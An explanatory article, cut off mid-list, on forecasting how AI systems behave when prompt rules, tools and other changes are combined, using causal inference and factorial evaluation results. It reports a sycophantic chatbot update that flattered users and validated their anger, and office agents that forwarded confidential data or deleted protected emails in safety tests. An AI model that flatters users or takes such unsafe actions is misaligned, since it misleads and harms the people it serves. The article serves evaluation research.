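# Predicting how an AI system behaves under combined interventions from evaluations of each one alone

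## What is being predicted when interventions are combined?

Developers of AI systems usually test changes one at a time and deploy them together. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an AI system or its surroundings, such as adding a rule to the system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives before any user message), giving the system access to a new tool, or fine-tuning it (training it further on a chosen set of examples). A *single-intervention result* is what an evaluator measures with exactly one intervention in place. Whoever approves a release needs the *combined* or *joint* result, the one with all the interventions in place, and must either test the combination or predict the result from the separate tests. Biologists face the same choice when they knock out genes one at a time and want to know what happens when two are missing. Much of the theory comes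 from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions.

Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can look up accounts and change them. Two teams have each made a change to the agent, and both changes ship next week. One team wrote a prompt rule telling the agent to confirm every account change with the customer, and the other added a refund tool. Each team runs the same test conversations with only its own change on and measures the share in which the agent does something harmful, such as altering the wrong account.

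Write f(a, b) for that share, the *outcome rate*. Here a is 1 if the rule is on and 0 if it is off, and b does the same for the tool. With some invented numbers:

| | Tool off | Tool on |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule off** | f(0,0) = 4% | f(0,1) = 10% |
| **Rule on** | f(1,0) = 2% | f(1,1) = ? |

The teams have measured three cells. The fourth represents the system customers will use, and the other three do not determine its value without further assumptions.

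OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that many small training adjustments are "independently tested and then combined" into each ChatGPT update. The April 2025 update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The resulting model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the reward signal that had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI had evaluated the combined model before launch, but it had no deployment test for sycophancy, and testing a combination shows its effects only on the outcomes measured.

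### Effects, interactions and scales

In the invented table the rule's effect with the tool off is f(1,0) − f(0,0), or −2 percentage points. The tool's effect with the rule off is +6. If the effects simply added up, the missing cell would be 4 − 2 + 6 = 8%. The *interaction* is the distance between the true value and that sum:

interaction = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

Suppose the joint test gives 5%. The interaction is then 5 − 2 − 10 + 4 = −3 points. Equivalently, the rule removes 2 points of harm when the tool is off and 5 when it is on, and the interaction is the difference between those effects.

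Whether two interventions interact also depends on the scale. The rule halves the harm rate and the tool multiplies it by 2.5, so multiplying their separate effects gives 4% × 0.5 × 2.5 = 5%, which matches the joint result. The same result therefore shows an interaction of −3 on the percentage-point scale and none on the ratio scale. A claim that two interventions "don't interact" is incomplete without a scale, and whether any one scale suits prompts and tools in general is an empirical question.

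Real interactions can be very large. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested office agents on simulated email, calendar, chat and document services. They ran the agents with and without files explaining how to operate each service, and with and without a prompt containing ten rules about safety and working method. In one of their set-ups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 0% of the ordinary tasks with neither addition and 58% with either one alone. Adding the two effects would predict 116%, which is impossible. With both, it completed 56%, an interaction of −60 points. That interaction is uncertain because it is calculated from four estimated completion rates. The 95% confidence interval around the 56% alone runs from 36% to 75%.

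Published experiments often report a *main effect* instead, which is easy to mistake for a single-intervention result. The main effect of a factor is the average of its effects over the settings of the other factors. In the refund example, the rule's main effect is the average of −2 and −5, or −3.5 points, and calculating it requires the fourth cell. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, show that common statistical methods implicitly use different weights in this average. They suggest choosing weights that fit the intended use. For example, if a third of the population will receive the second factor, its "on" setting should get a weight of one third. When the interaction is zero, the weights don't matter because the effect is the same at every setting.

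An intervention's main effect, which averages over the settings of the other interventions, can differ substantially from its effect in a particular setting. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) had an agent translate 400 mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. They ran a *factorial experiment*, testing every on/off combination of three factors: drafts from a specialised model, feedback from the Lean compiler, and a search tool for looking up definitions. The main effect of search was +6.8 points of faithful translations. Search added 13.25 points over the plain model when it was the only tool, but about 1.2 points when compiler feedback was already on. The main effect was therefore about half the effect of search alone and more than five times the effect of adding search to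 an agent with compiler feedback.

These comparisons assume that only the factors themselves change between cells. The *evaluation setting* is everything else the evaluator holds fixed: the model version, the rest of the prompt, the other tools, the mix of tasks, the grader, the users, and the *harness*, which is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and carries out its actions. Zhang and colleagues kept the core instructions word for word identical and changed only the block of the prompt that declares the tools, so that the effect of better wording would not be mistaken for the effect of a better tool. But in their all-off cell, the plain model answered once, outside the agent's loop of repeated steps, so the 13.25 points include any effect of the loop itself.

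### Why not test everything?

With two factors, it is usually sensible to run the fourth cell, but k on/off factors have 2^k combinations. Ten factors have 1,024, while testing the ten one at a time, plus a baseline with everything off, takes 11 conditions. *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* (2020) uses this contrast to argue for prediction, since the number of single-variable experiments grows only linearly with the number of variables.

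In ClawsBench, each condition consisted of 44 tasks with 5 repeats, or 220 trials. At that rate, the 11 conditions would need 2,420 trials and the full 1,024 would need 225,280. Li and colleagues ran 7,224 trials in all. Even with only two factors, they tested all four combinations for just five of their eleven pairings of a model with a harness, because, they say, frontier models are expensive. For five other pairings they ran only "both off" and "both on", so they know the combined effect but not the separate ones, which is the reverse of the problem considered here.

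### Factors that nobody sets

So far the evaluator has set every factor, and any intervention she did not apply was off. But many factors that matter in an AI system are not set by the evaluator. An agent with a tool chooses whether to call it, and a user chooses whether to paste in a long document. Researchers use structural causal models to reason about such factors.

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. For the refund agent, with R for the prompt rule, T for whether the agent calls the refund tool, C for the character of the customer's request, and Y for harm, it might look like this:

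- T := g(R, C, noise)
- Y := h(R, T, C, noise)

The notation *do(T = 1)* means that somebody sets T to 1 from outside. Formally, this replaces the equation for T with T := 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting T differs from looking at conversations in which the agent happened to call the tool. An angry or ambiguous request may make a call more likely and also make harm more likely, regardless of the call's own effect. C is then a *confounder*, a common cause of a factor and the outcome. An evaluator who has measured C can correct for it by comparing conversations with and without a call among similar requests. She cannot do this for unmeasured confounders, which cause most of the problems.

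Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, supply numbers that show the danger. They gave seven models a tool for fetching web pages, along with harmful requests that each included a page address, and let the models decide whether to fetch. The rate of fetching ran from 7.8% for Mistral-7B to 89.9% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Nawal and colleagues then split the total harm rate by that decision:

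P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

For Mistral-7B, every response after a call was harmful, compared with 64.5% of the responses without one. The formula divides up the harm that occurred and does not give the effect of do(call), so forcing the model to fetch would not necessarily raise harm from 64.5% to 100%. The model fetched on only about 23 of the requests, and those may well be requests it would have answered harmfully anyway.

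That effect is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind available, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) explains that a joint effect is not identifiable if two causal models predict the same results for everything the evaluator can observe but different results for the joint intervention. More trials will narrow a confidence interval but cannot show which of the two models is correct.

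### Two versions of the problem

The prediction problem therefore comes in two versions, and a theorem about one may be useless for the other.

In the *controlled version*, the evaluator sets every factor, so confounding is not a concern. Testing the rule alone means do(R = 1, T = 0), which gives the cell f(1,0). Prediction is difficult because the separate tests include no run with both factors on.

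In the *free version*, the evaluator sets one factor and leaves the rest to the system and its users. Testing the rule alone means do(R = 1), with the agent free to call the tool or not. The result mixes runs with and without tool calls, and the rule may have changed the proportion of each. In experiments by Nawal and colleagues, a safety warning, a discouraging tool description, or both cut fetching on harmful requests by 14.2 points on average across six models. The measured effect of the warning in such a system therefore includes some effect of using the tool less.

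Adding the effects of separate interventions can give the wrong prediction even when nothing interacts. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) gives an example in which all the equations are linear. Raising one variable by one unit raises the outcome by 1.49 if all other variables are free to respond, but by only 0.99 if a second variable is held fixed. Holding the second variable fixed removes the 0.50 of the effect that passes through it.

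One advantage of the free version is that some runs will have both factors on, because the agent called the tool unprompted while the rule was in force. These runs give information about the combination that the controlled version lacks. Confounding may distort this information, and much of the theory is about when an analyst can correct the distortion.

Most of the causal literature concerns the free version. Kekić and colleagues, for example, assume one dataset in which every variable runs freely and another for each variable that somebody sets. Most AI evaluations belong to the controlled version, since an evaluator switches prompts, tools and fine-tunes on and off by hand. *Intervention Generalization* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues, 2023) uses a notation that covers both versions by labelling each factor "forced on", "forced off" or "left alone". The last two are the same for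 a prompt rule, because the rule is absent unless a developer writes it, but for a tool call they are different conditions with different outcome rates.

An evaluator can often choose between the controlled and free versions of the problem by choosing what counts as the intervention. The problem is controlled if the intervention is *making the tool available*, because she sets that however the agent then behaves, and free if it is *using the tool*. Zhang and colleagues set availability, and the agent's tool use changed with it. On the 384 problems with complete logs, an agent with compiler feedback alone called the compiler 1,496 times, but only 1,050 times when it also had search. Their factorial table still correctly reports what each combination of available tools achieves, but it would be a poor guide to how an agent performs when its compiler calls are capped.

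### Two gaps to cross

A prediction may have to carry over from one evaluation setting to another, as well as from single interventions to combined ones. A change of setting can alter behavior even when only one intervention is involved. Li and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the same service files in two harnesses. It took unsafe actions in 18% of safety trials in OpenClaw and 48% in Gemini CLI. They trace the difference to a safety checker in Gemini CLI that permits an action whenever the checker itself fails. For three other models, with both interventions on, switching harness changed the unsafe-action rate by only 3 percentage points or less. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also argues that safety properties may not transfer across deployment configurations.

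Statisticians know this second gap from medicine, where a trial enrols one group of patients and doctors treat another. *Data Integration in Causal Inference* (Shi, Pan and Miao, 2021) distinguishes confounding, which undermines conclusions about the people in a study, from selection bias, which undermines extending those conclusions to people outside it. *Transportability* is the question of whether one can compute an effect in a target setting from results in other settings. Its formal tools include diagrams that mark where two settings differ. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) covers the wider task of *data fusion*, which is combining datasets from different populations and different interventions to answer one question.

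The two gaps often occur together. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, that capped the length of the model's messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After release the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", and Anthropic removed it four days later. The company found the damage by deleting prompt lines to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations than before, one of which showed a 3% drop. The line's interaction with other prompt changes is an example of the gap between single and combined interventions, and the narrower set of tasks in the earlier testing is an example of the gap between settings. Anthropic did not say how much of the harm came from each.

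## Why do separate results leave the combined result open?

Even when the evaluation setting stays fixed, the refund agent's evaluators cannot deduce the fourth cell of their table from the other three. A programmer could build an agent that matches all three measured cells and has any harm rate from 0% to 100% in the fourth, by adding one line to the harness that makes the agent do harm with probability v when the rule and the tool are both on. That line never runs during the separate tests, so v does not affect their results.

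### Redundancy and complementarity

Ordinary systems can differ in the same way without anyone planting such a line. Two interventions are *redundant* when either is enough to produce an effect, so that the second adds nothing. They are *complementary* when the effect requires both. Suppose a company has two versions of the refund agent and two safeguards, the confirmation rule and a cap on the size of refunds. It runs 100 test conversations, which divide up as follows (the numbers are invented):

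| The agent does harm... | Redundant agent | Complementary agent |
|---|---|---|
| never | 60 | 60 |
| unless at least one safeguard is on | 10 | 0 |
| unless the rule is on | 0 | 10 |
| unless the cap is on | 0 | 10 |
| unless both safeguards are on | 0 | 20 |
| always | 30 | 0 |

Each agent does harm in 40 conversations with no safeguards, and in 30 with either the rule or the cap alone. With both on, the redundant agent still does harm in 30, because the cap prevents harm in the same ten conversations as the rule, while the complementary agent does harm in none. Adding the separate effects gives a prediction of 20, which is wrong for both agents.

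Records of individual conversations help a little, because they would show that the safeguards fixed the same ten conversations in one agent and different ones in the other. But if a conversation goes wrong with no safeguard and with each safeguard alone, the records don't show whether using both would fix it. They also don't rule out a conflict, where a conversation that either safeguard fixes alone goes wrong with both on.

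Both patterns occur inside language models. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) examines circuits, the sets of connections in a network that carry out a particular behavior. The experimenters removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output changed. When the component worked like an OR gate, removing one connection had little effect because the other was enough. When it worked like an AND gate, removing one did about as much damage as removing both. A researcher who removed only one connection at a time could easily conclude that neither input to an OR gate mattered.

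The result of testing one component at a time also depends on whether the evaluator adds it or removes it. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) compares all 16 combinations of four components, on the grounds that single-component tests cannot reveal two components that help only when combined. Each of those two looks useless when the evaluator adds it alone to a bare agent, but looks responsible for the entire gain when she removes it alone from the full agent.

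Large interactions need not be common, even though the results with neither intervention and with each one alone place no limit on the result with both. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) covers all 16 combinations of four features in a system that looks up documents before answering. One feature raised the quality score by 0.29 alone but by only about 0.06 once a second feature was on, which looks like redundancy. The evidence for this is weak, because the interaction was the only one of eleven whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, which is about what chance would produce, and it shrank when other language models did the grading. Otherwise, an additive model described the results well.

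*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports a possible example of complementarity. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, two components each lowered an agent's score by about 0.07 when added separately. With both, the agent scored higher than expected from the results for smaller combinations. The estimated surplus was 0.175, but its 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.352, and the surplus was close to zero on a set of school mathematics problems.

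### When some factors are left free

In the free version of the problem, some runs may happen to contain the combination of interest. Kekić and colleagues give an example in which such runs are no help. It consists of two causal models in which every variable is 0 or 1:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A1 := | C | C |
| A2 := | A1 and C and V2 | A1 and C and V2 |
| Y := | A1 and A2 and C and U | A2 and C and U |

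C, V2 and U are independent binary variables, each equal to 1 with probability p, and the evaluator sees none of them. C is the confounder. Suppose C is 1 if the customer's request is ambiguous, A1 is 1 if the agent opens the customer's account record, A2 is 1 if the agent issues a refund, and Y is 1 if the agent does harm. In the first model, a refund can do harm only if the record is open, while in the second it can do harm either way.

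The evaluator has data from runs in which she set nothing, runs in which she set only A1, and runs in which she set only A2. The two models agree on all of it:

- **Nothing set.** If C = 0, which has probability 1 − p, then A1, A2 and Y are all 0. If C = 1, then A1 = 1 and A2 equals V2. The agent therefore opens the record without issuing a refund with probability p(1 − p). It opens the record and issues a refund with probability p², and harm then follows if U = 1, which makes the overall harm rate p³. The agent never issues a refund without opening the record, so the extra "A1 and" in the first model makes no difference.
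- **Only A1 set.** With do(A1 = 0), A2 and Y are always 0. With do(A1 = 1), the first model's extra condition is automatically true. In both models there is no refund with probability 1 − p², a harmless refund with probability p²(1 − p), and a harmful one with probability p³.
- **Only A2 set.** With do(A2 = 0), Y is always 0 and A1 still equals C. With do(A2 = 1), A1 also still equals C, so "A1 and C and U" is the same as "C and U". In both models the record stays closed and no harm follows with probability 1 − p. The record is open without harm with probability p(1 − p), and open with harm with probability p².

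Now the evaluator sets both factors, forcing the refund while keeping the record closed (do(A1 = 0, A2 = 1)). In the first model, Y is always 0 because A1 is 0. In the second, Y equals "C and U", which is 1 with probability p². If p is one half, the harm rate is 0% in the first model and 25% in the second, and the data fit both models equally well.

The data contain runs with both a refund and a closed record, because this combination occurs under do(A2 = 1) whenever C = 0. But C = 0 means the request was unambiguous, and in both models such requests never lead to harm. The models disagree only about ambiguous requests with a closed record and a forced refund, and the data contain no such runs. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) states more generally that if a policy never takes some action in some context, data from that policy cannot identify the action's effect there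 unless an assumption links it to effects in other contexts.

A controlled test of the second intervention alone, with the first held off, would have avoided this problem because it implements do(A1 = 0, A2 = 1) and measures the disputed rate directly. It still would not measure the rate with both interventions on, though in this example the two models happen to give the same value for that rate, p².

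*Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* contains an earlier and simpler pair of the same kind. All the randomness comes from one coin flip, and the combined intervention gives 0 in one case and p in the other.

### Why more trials don't help

More trials reduce the statistical noise in a measured rate, but they do not reduce non-identifiability. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, takes this distinction from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who proposed in 1949 that analysts suppose they know the exact probability distribution behind the data and ask what they still cannot infer. In the two-model example, an analyst could know every listed probability exactly and still not know whether the joint harm rate is 0 or p². Manski concludes that only a stronger assumption or a different kind of data can help.

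More data of the same kind can make a wrong forecast look better. In the original refund example, adding the effects predicted 8% for the combination. The 95% confidence interval around that sum is about 5 points either side with 220 trials per cell, and about half a point either side (7.5% to 8.5%) with 22,000. If the true combined rate is 5%, only the smaller study's interval includes it. The interval reflects uncertainty about the sum of the separate effects, but not about the evaluator's assumption that this sum equals the combined result.

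In *Stable but Hidden*, Sevi and Laulainen (2026) calculate the size of the unavoidable error. They study materials in which chemists have measured two elements separately but never together, and note that double gene knockouts and drug combinations have the same structure. Let x_A and x_B be the amounts of the two elements, and suppose a function g fits all the data. Then g + λ·x_A·x_B fits equally well for any λ, because the added term is zero whenever either element is absent.

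Suppose the separate results for a set of on/off interventions are consistent with a combined result of either g + λ or g − λ. An analyst has the same data in both cases, so she makes the same prediction, v. The average of the two squared errors is (v − g)² + λ², which is at least λ², so her prediction is off by λ or more in at least one case. For example, if the refund agent's combined rate could be 5% or 11%, no method can guarantee an error below 3 points, however many separate trials it uses.

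Comparing several forecasting models does not expose the problem either, since they may all fill in the missing joint results in the same way. When Sevi and Laulainen tested this on materials data, disagreement among models trained without joint measurements poorly predicted which pairs of elements the models would get wrong. In another test, they deleted the property labels for materials containing both elements of a pair. This worsened a model's ranking of materials by stability for 27 of 30 pairs, and the loss was larger than when they deleted other data in matched controls.

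### The reverse problem

Testing only the combination doesn't show what each change does alone. The ClawsBench agent did about as well with either addition alone as with both, but comparing only "both off" with "both on" would not have shown this. A developer has this problem when a system misbehaves after several changes are made together and she has to decide which one to withdraw.

Leaving some factors free does not solve the reverse problem either. Jeunen, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Causal Effects from Sets of Interventions*, prove this with another pair of models, in which a single coin U, equal to 1 with probability p, supplies all the noise:

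| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| X1 := | U | U |
| X2 := | X1 × U | U |
| Y := | X1 × X2 × U | X1 × X2 × U |
| X2 under do(X1 = 0) | always 0 | 1 with probability p |
| Y under do(X1 = 0) | always 0 | always 0 |

When nothing is set, all three variables equal U in both models. When both factors are set, the models agree again because they share the equation for Y. They differ only when X1 is set to 0 and X2 is left free, and then only in X2. This pair shows that joint tests may not reveal how one factor changes another, but the outcome Y is the same in both models.

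In a second pair of models, with continuous variables, the outcome also differs. In both models, X1 is random noise with mean zero and Y is X1 × X2 plus noise. In the first model, X2 is X1 plus a noise term that always equals the noise in X1. In the second, X2 is exactly 2 × X1. X2 is therefore twice X1 in both models when nobody intervenes. Joint tests cannot distinguish the models, because setting X2 overrides its response to X1. But if only X1 is set, for example to 3, the average of Y is 9 in the first model and 18 in the second.

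### Naming the assumption

Every forecast of a combined result from separate results rests on an assumption that those results do not supply. Adding the effects assumes no interaction on the percentage-point scale, and multiplying them assumes none on the ratio scale. Training a machine-learning model on the separate results also involves an assumption, though a less visible one. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues point out that if no two interventions were ever on together, it is unclear why an off-the-shelf model's built-in assumptions should be informative about pairs.

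Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, writes that he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. This weakens a common defense of additivity, that scientists should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. In the refund example, that preference wouldn't settle the question anyway, since "the effects add" and "the effects multiply" are about equally simple. Manski calls extending results with untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation", and would rather researchers report the range of values that the data and credible assumptions allow.

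Some assumptions are easier to defend than others. Kekić and colleagues prove that the joint effect can be computed if each factor, together with its own confounder, makes a separate additive contribution to the outcome. Their counterexample violates that condition because its factors combine through a logical "and". Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues instead have the analyst state which interventions act on which parts of the system, which she can sometimes test on data she already has. Even a plain additive forecast is more useful when its assumption is stated. If the forecast reads "8%, if the rule removes as many percentage points of harm with the tool on as with it off", the release team can see what to check before they rely on the number.

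## How well do simple rules predict combined prompts and tools?

An evaluator who can't test two interventions together can still forecast their combined result with a simple rule. Four such rules need only the system's success rates without modification (p0), with intervention A alone (pA), and with intervention B alone (pB). Three experiments from 2026 have published results for both separate and combined interventions, so one can test the rules by forecasting the combined results from the others and comparing the forecasts with the measured values.

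### Four rules

| Rule | Forecast with both interventions |
|---|---|
| Add the effects | pA + pB − p0 |
| Multiply the failure rates | 1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB) / (1 − p0) |
| Add on the log-odds scale | L(pA) + L(pB) − L(p0), converted back to a rate, where L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) |
| Take the best single result | the larger of pA and pB |

Suppose that neither intervention makes the system fail a task it would otherwise complete, and that no task needs both. Each intervention alone then fixes some of the plain system's failures, but we don't know how many of those failures the two have in common. Adding the effects assumes that they have none in common. Taking the best single result assumes that the weaker intervention fixes only failures that the stronger one also fixes. Multiplying the failure rates assumes that the two overlap as much as they would by chance.

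Pharmacologists call the multiplying rule *Bliss independence*. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* gives the original example of an organism exposed to two lethal compounds that may damage different vital systems. The share of organisms that survives both is the share that survives the first times the share that survives the second. Dividing by 1 − p0 adapts the formula to a system that fails only some of its tasks before any intervention. *Combination Cancer Therapy and Reference Models for Assessing Drug Synergy in Glioblastoma* notes that the model applies only to effects expressed as probabilities. It therefore suits pass rates better than quality scores.

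Adding the separate effects and multiplying the failure rates give different forecasts unless one of the interventions has no effect. If the interventions separately raise the success rate by a and b from a baseline of p0, multiplying forecasts a combined success rate that is lower than adding does by a × b / (1 − p0). With a baseline of 20%, the gap is a twentieth of a point for two effects of 2 points each and more than 11 points for two effects of 30 points each.

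The multiplying rule's prediction also depends on which outcome's rates are multiplied. In the invented refund example, multiplying the harm rates gave a harm rate of 5% for the combination. Multiplying the harmless rates instead gives 0.98 × 0.90 / 0.96, or 91.9% harmless, so the predicted harm rate is 8.1%.

The log-odds rule gives the same forecast whether it is applied to success rates or failure rates. The *odds* of success are p / (1 − p), so a rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, assumes that effects combine this way unless the analyst adds interaction terms. The rule's forecasts always stay between 0% and 100%, while adding changes in the success rate can give forecasts outside that range.

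The log-odds rule, which adds the interventions' effects on the log-odds of success, can hold for every task and still mispredict the average success rate. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% rate. Two interventions each multiply the odds of success by 9 on every task, and together they multiply them by 81, as the rule predicts. The average success rate is 50.0% with neither intervention, 74.4% with either one and 94.9% with both. An evaluator who has only the averages would see each intervention raise the odds from 1 to 2.9 and would forecast 89.4% for the pair. Adding the changes in success rate avoids this problem, because if that rule holds for each task, it also holds for the average.

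Adding and multiplying can both mislead when a second intervention acts like an extra dose of the first. *Analysis of drug combinations* gives a simulated example in which 4 units of either of two drugs produce an effect of 25%. For 4 units of each together, adding predicts 50% and Bliss independence, the multiplying rule, predicts just under 44%. But 8 units of either drug alone produce 91%. If the combination produced 60%, it would exceed both predictions and look like synergy, even though doubling the dose of one drug would work much better. Two prompt rules that repeat an instruction could behave this way if the model tends to miss the first mention and follow the second.

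### Three tools for writing formal mathematics

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues on agents that translate theorems into Lean covers all eight combinations of three tools. The plain model translated 19.75% of the 400 theorems faithfully. The rate was 61.25% with compiler feedback alone, 33.00% with search alone, and 24.50% with drafts from the specialized model alone. For feedback plus search, the rules work out as follows:

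- **Add:** 61.25 + 33.00 − 19.75 = 74.5%.
- **Multiply the failure rates:** 38.75% × 67.00% / 80.25% = 32.4% failures, or 67.6% success.
- **Log-odds:** the odds are 1.58 with feedback, 0.49 with search and 0.25 with neither. Without rounding, the first two multiplied together and divided by the third give 3.16, or 76.0%.
- **Best single result:** 61.3%.

The measured rate was 62.0%. The other combinations, in percent:

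| Tools | Add | Multiply failures | Log-odds | Best single | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback + search | 74.5 | 67.6 | 76.0 | 61.3 | **62.0** |
| Feedback + drafts | 66.0 | 63.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | **58.8** |
| Search + drafts | 37.8 | 37.0 | 39.4 | 33.0 | **36.0** |
| All three | 79.3 | 69.6 | 80.7 | 61.3 | **60.5** |

Using the best single result as the prediction comes within 3 percentage points every time. Adding the separate effects misses by 10 points on average, and the log-odds rule misses by almost 12. With 400 theorems, the sampling error on a rate near 60% is about plus or minus 5 points, so sampling error could explain the small misses but not those of 12 to 20 points.

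The way the tools are built partly explains this. Search gets a symbol's type and definition from the same Lean installation that produces the compiler's error messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent with compiler feedback can get much of the same information from those messages. Someone who knew this could have guessed in advance that search and feedback would help the agent prove mostly the same additional theorems. Search and drafts use different sources, and multiplying is off by only 1 point for that pair. The explanation fits feedback plus drafts less well. They also use different sources, but together they did slightly worse than feedback alone, perhaps because a poor draft kept the agent working from a bad starting point.

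The plain model ran outside the agent's loop, so adding the effects counts any benefit of the loop twice. This probably explains only a little of the error, because the agent with drafts alone also had the loop and beat the one-shot baseline by only 4.75 points. No single corrected baseline would make adding exactly right for all three pairs, since the looped baseline would have to be 32.25% for feedback plus search, 27.0% for feedback plus drafts and 21.5% for search plus drafts.

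The rule that best predicts one outcome may poorly predict another outcome of the same runs. A translation must compile to be faithful. Zhang and colleagues also report compilation rates: 26.25% for the plain model, 91.5% with feedback, 45.5% with search, and 87.25% with both. Adding the two gains to the plain model's rate gives 110.75%, which is impossible. The other rules give 93.7%, 96.2% and 91.5%. These are all too high because adding search to the agent with feedback made its output compile slightly less often.

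The success of the best-single rule is also weak evidence about other models. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with all three tools. These models translated about 28% of the theorems faithfully in one shot, compared with about 20% for GPT-5.2, but all three agents ended between 60% and 66%. The similar final scores could reflect a ceiling set by the benchmark or the tools, but the rules can't be checked on the other two models without their single-tool results.

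### Service files and prompt rules for office agents

The office agents that Li and colleagues tested in ClawsBench could have two additions, the files on how to operate each service (*service files* below) and the prompt with ten rules (*prompt rules*). For the five pairings of a model with a harness that have results for all four combinations, the success rates on the 20 ordinary tasks were, in percent:

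| Model and harness | Neither | Rules only | Files only | Add | Multiply failures | Log-odds | Best single | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 0 | 26 | 22 | 48 | 42 | – | 26 | **39** |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 2 | 27 | 26 | 51 | 45 | 86 | 27 | **41** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 8 | 62 | 55 | 109 | 81 | 96 | 62 | **58** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0 | 58 | 58 | 116 | 82 | – | 58 | **56** |
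| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 10 | 59 | 56 | 105 | 80 | 94 | 59 | **61** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's base completion rate is 8%. The files alone add 47 points and the rules alone add 54, so adding the effects forecasts 109%, but the agent completed 58% with both. Using the best single result as the forecast comes within 4 points of the measurement for Pro and both Sonnet agents. For Flash-Lite, the weakest model, that forecast is 13 or 14 points too low, and multiplying the failure rates predicts best. Li and colleagues describe the effects for Flash-Lite as approximately additive because the interactions of −9 and −10 points were not statistically significant. This is weak support for additivity, because the 95% confidence interval around Flash-Lite's 39% in OpenClaw runs from 21% to 57%, and adding, multiplying and taking the best single result all give forecasts within that range.

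The log-odds rule does worst because some baselines are at or near 0%. A rate of 0% has no finite log-odds, so statisticians often add half a success and half a failure to each count. For Flash-Lite in OpenClaw, this correction produces a forecast of about 95%. When the baseline is close to zero, the forecast depends heavily on whether the plain agent happened to complete zero, one or two tasks.

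The adding rule also predicts poorly when the baseline is very low. Without the service files or the prompt rules, the agents in OpenClaw often gave up within three steps, and across the baseline runs they invented more than a thousand commands that the services did not recognize. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked information about their surroundings more than they lacked ability. The agent gets the commands from the service files, and from the prompt rules it at least learns that it is working on email, calendars and documents through command-line tools. Either one was probably enough to get a strong model started, so adding their effects counts that benefit twice. Some tasks may also have been too hard for the stronger models even after they got started. Even the best-performing agent failed all five attempts at 16 of the 44 tasks.

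The results for unsafe actions are more worrying for anyone who relies on separate tests. The 24 safety tasks tempt the agent to do things like forward confidential figures or delete protected emails. The share of trials with an unsafe action, in percent:

| Model and harness | Neither | Rules only | Files only | Both | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 0 | 17 | 18 | 23 | −12 |
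| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 0 | 13 | 48 | 33 | −28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 4 | 14 | 18 | 10 | −18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0 | 15 | 9 | 13 | −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 1 | 15 | 21 | 13 | −22 |

Tested alone, the prompt rules made all of these agents less safe, although half of the rules are about safety. The plain agents had committed few unsafe acts because they did very little, and they safely completed at most 3% of the safety tasks. When Li and colleagues gave the rules to agents that already had the service files, the rate of unsafe actions fell in three of the five pairings, with the largest drop from 48% to 33%. An evaluator who had only the separate results for that agent and added the effects would have forecast 61%, and might have left out the safety rules because they seemed harmful.

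Only the interactions for Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI (−27.5 points before rounding) and Sonnet in Claude Code (−21.9) remained significant after Li and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. All five interactions were in the same direction, partly because of how the researchers wrote the rules. They wrote them to address mistakes they had found in 1,200 runs of Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI with the service files on and the rules off. Developers often write prompts to correct the side effects of another change, and such prompts should be expected to interact with that change.

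### Five components in 32 combinations

*More Is Not Always Better* reports a larger factorial experiment, with all 32 combinations of five components that developers commonly add to agents:

- **Planning:** an instruction to plan before each action.
- **Tool use:** commands for searching, looking up keywords and submitting an answer.
- **Memory:** an instruction to keep track of what the agent has found.
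- **Structured reasoning:** a fixed format for each reasoning step.
- **Reflection:** a prompt to evaluate the last step.

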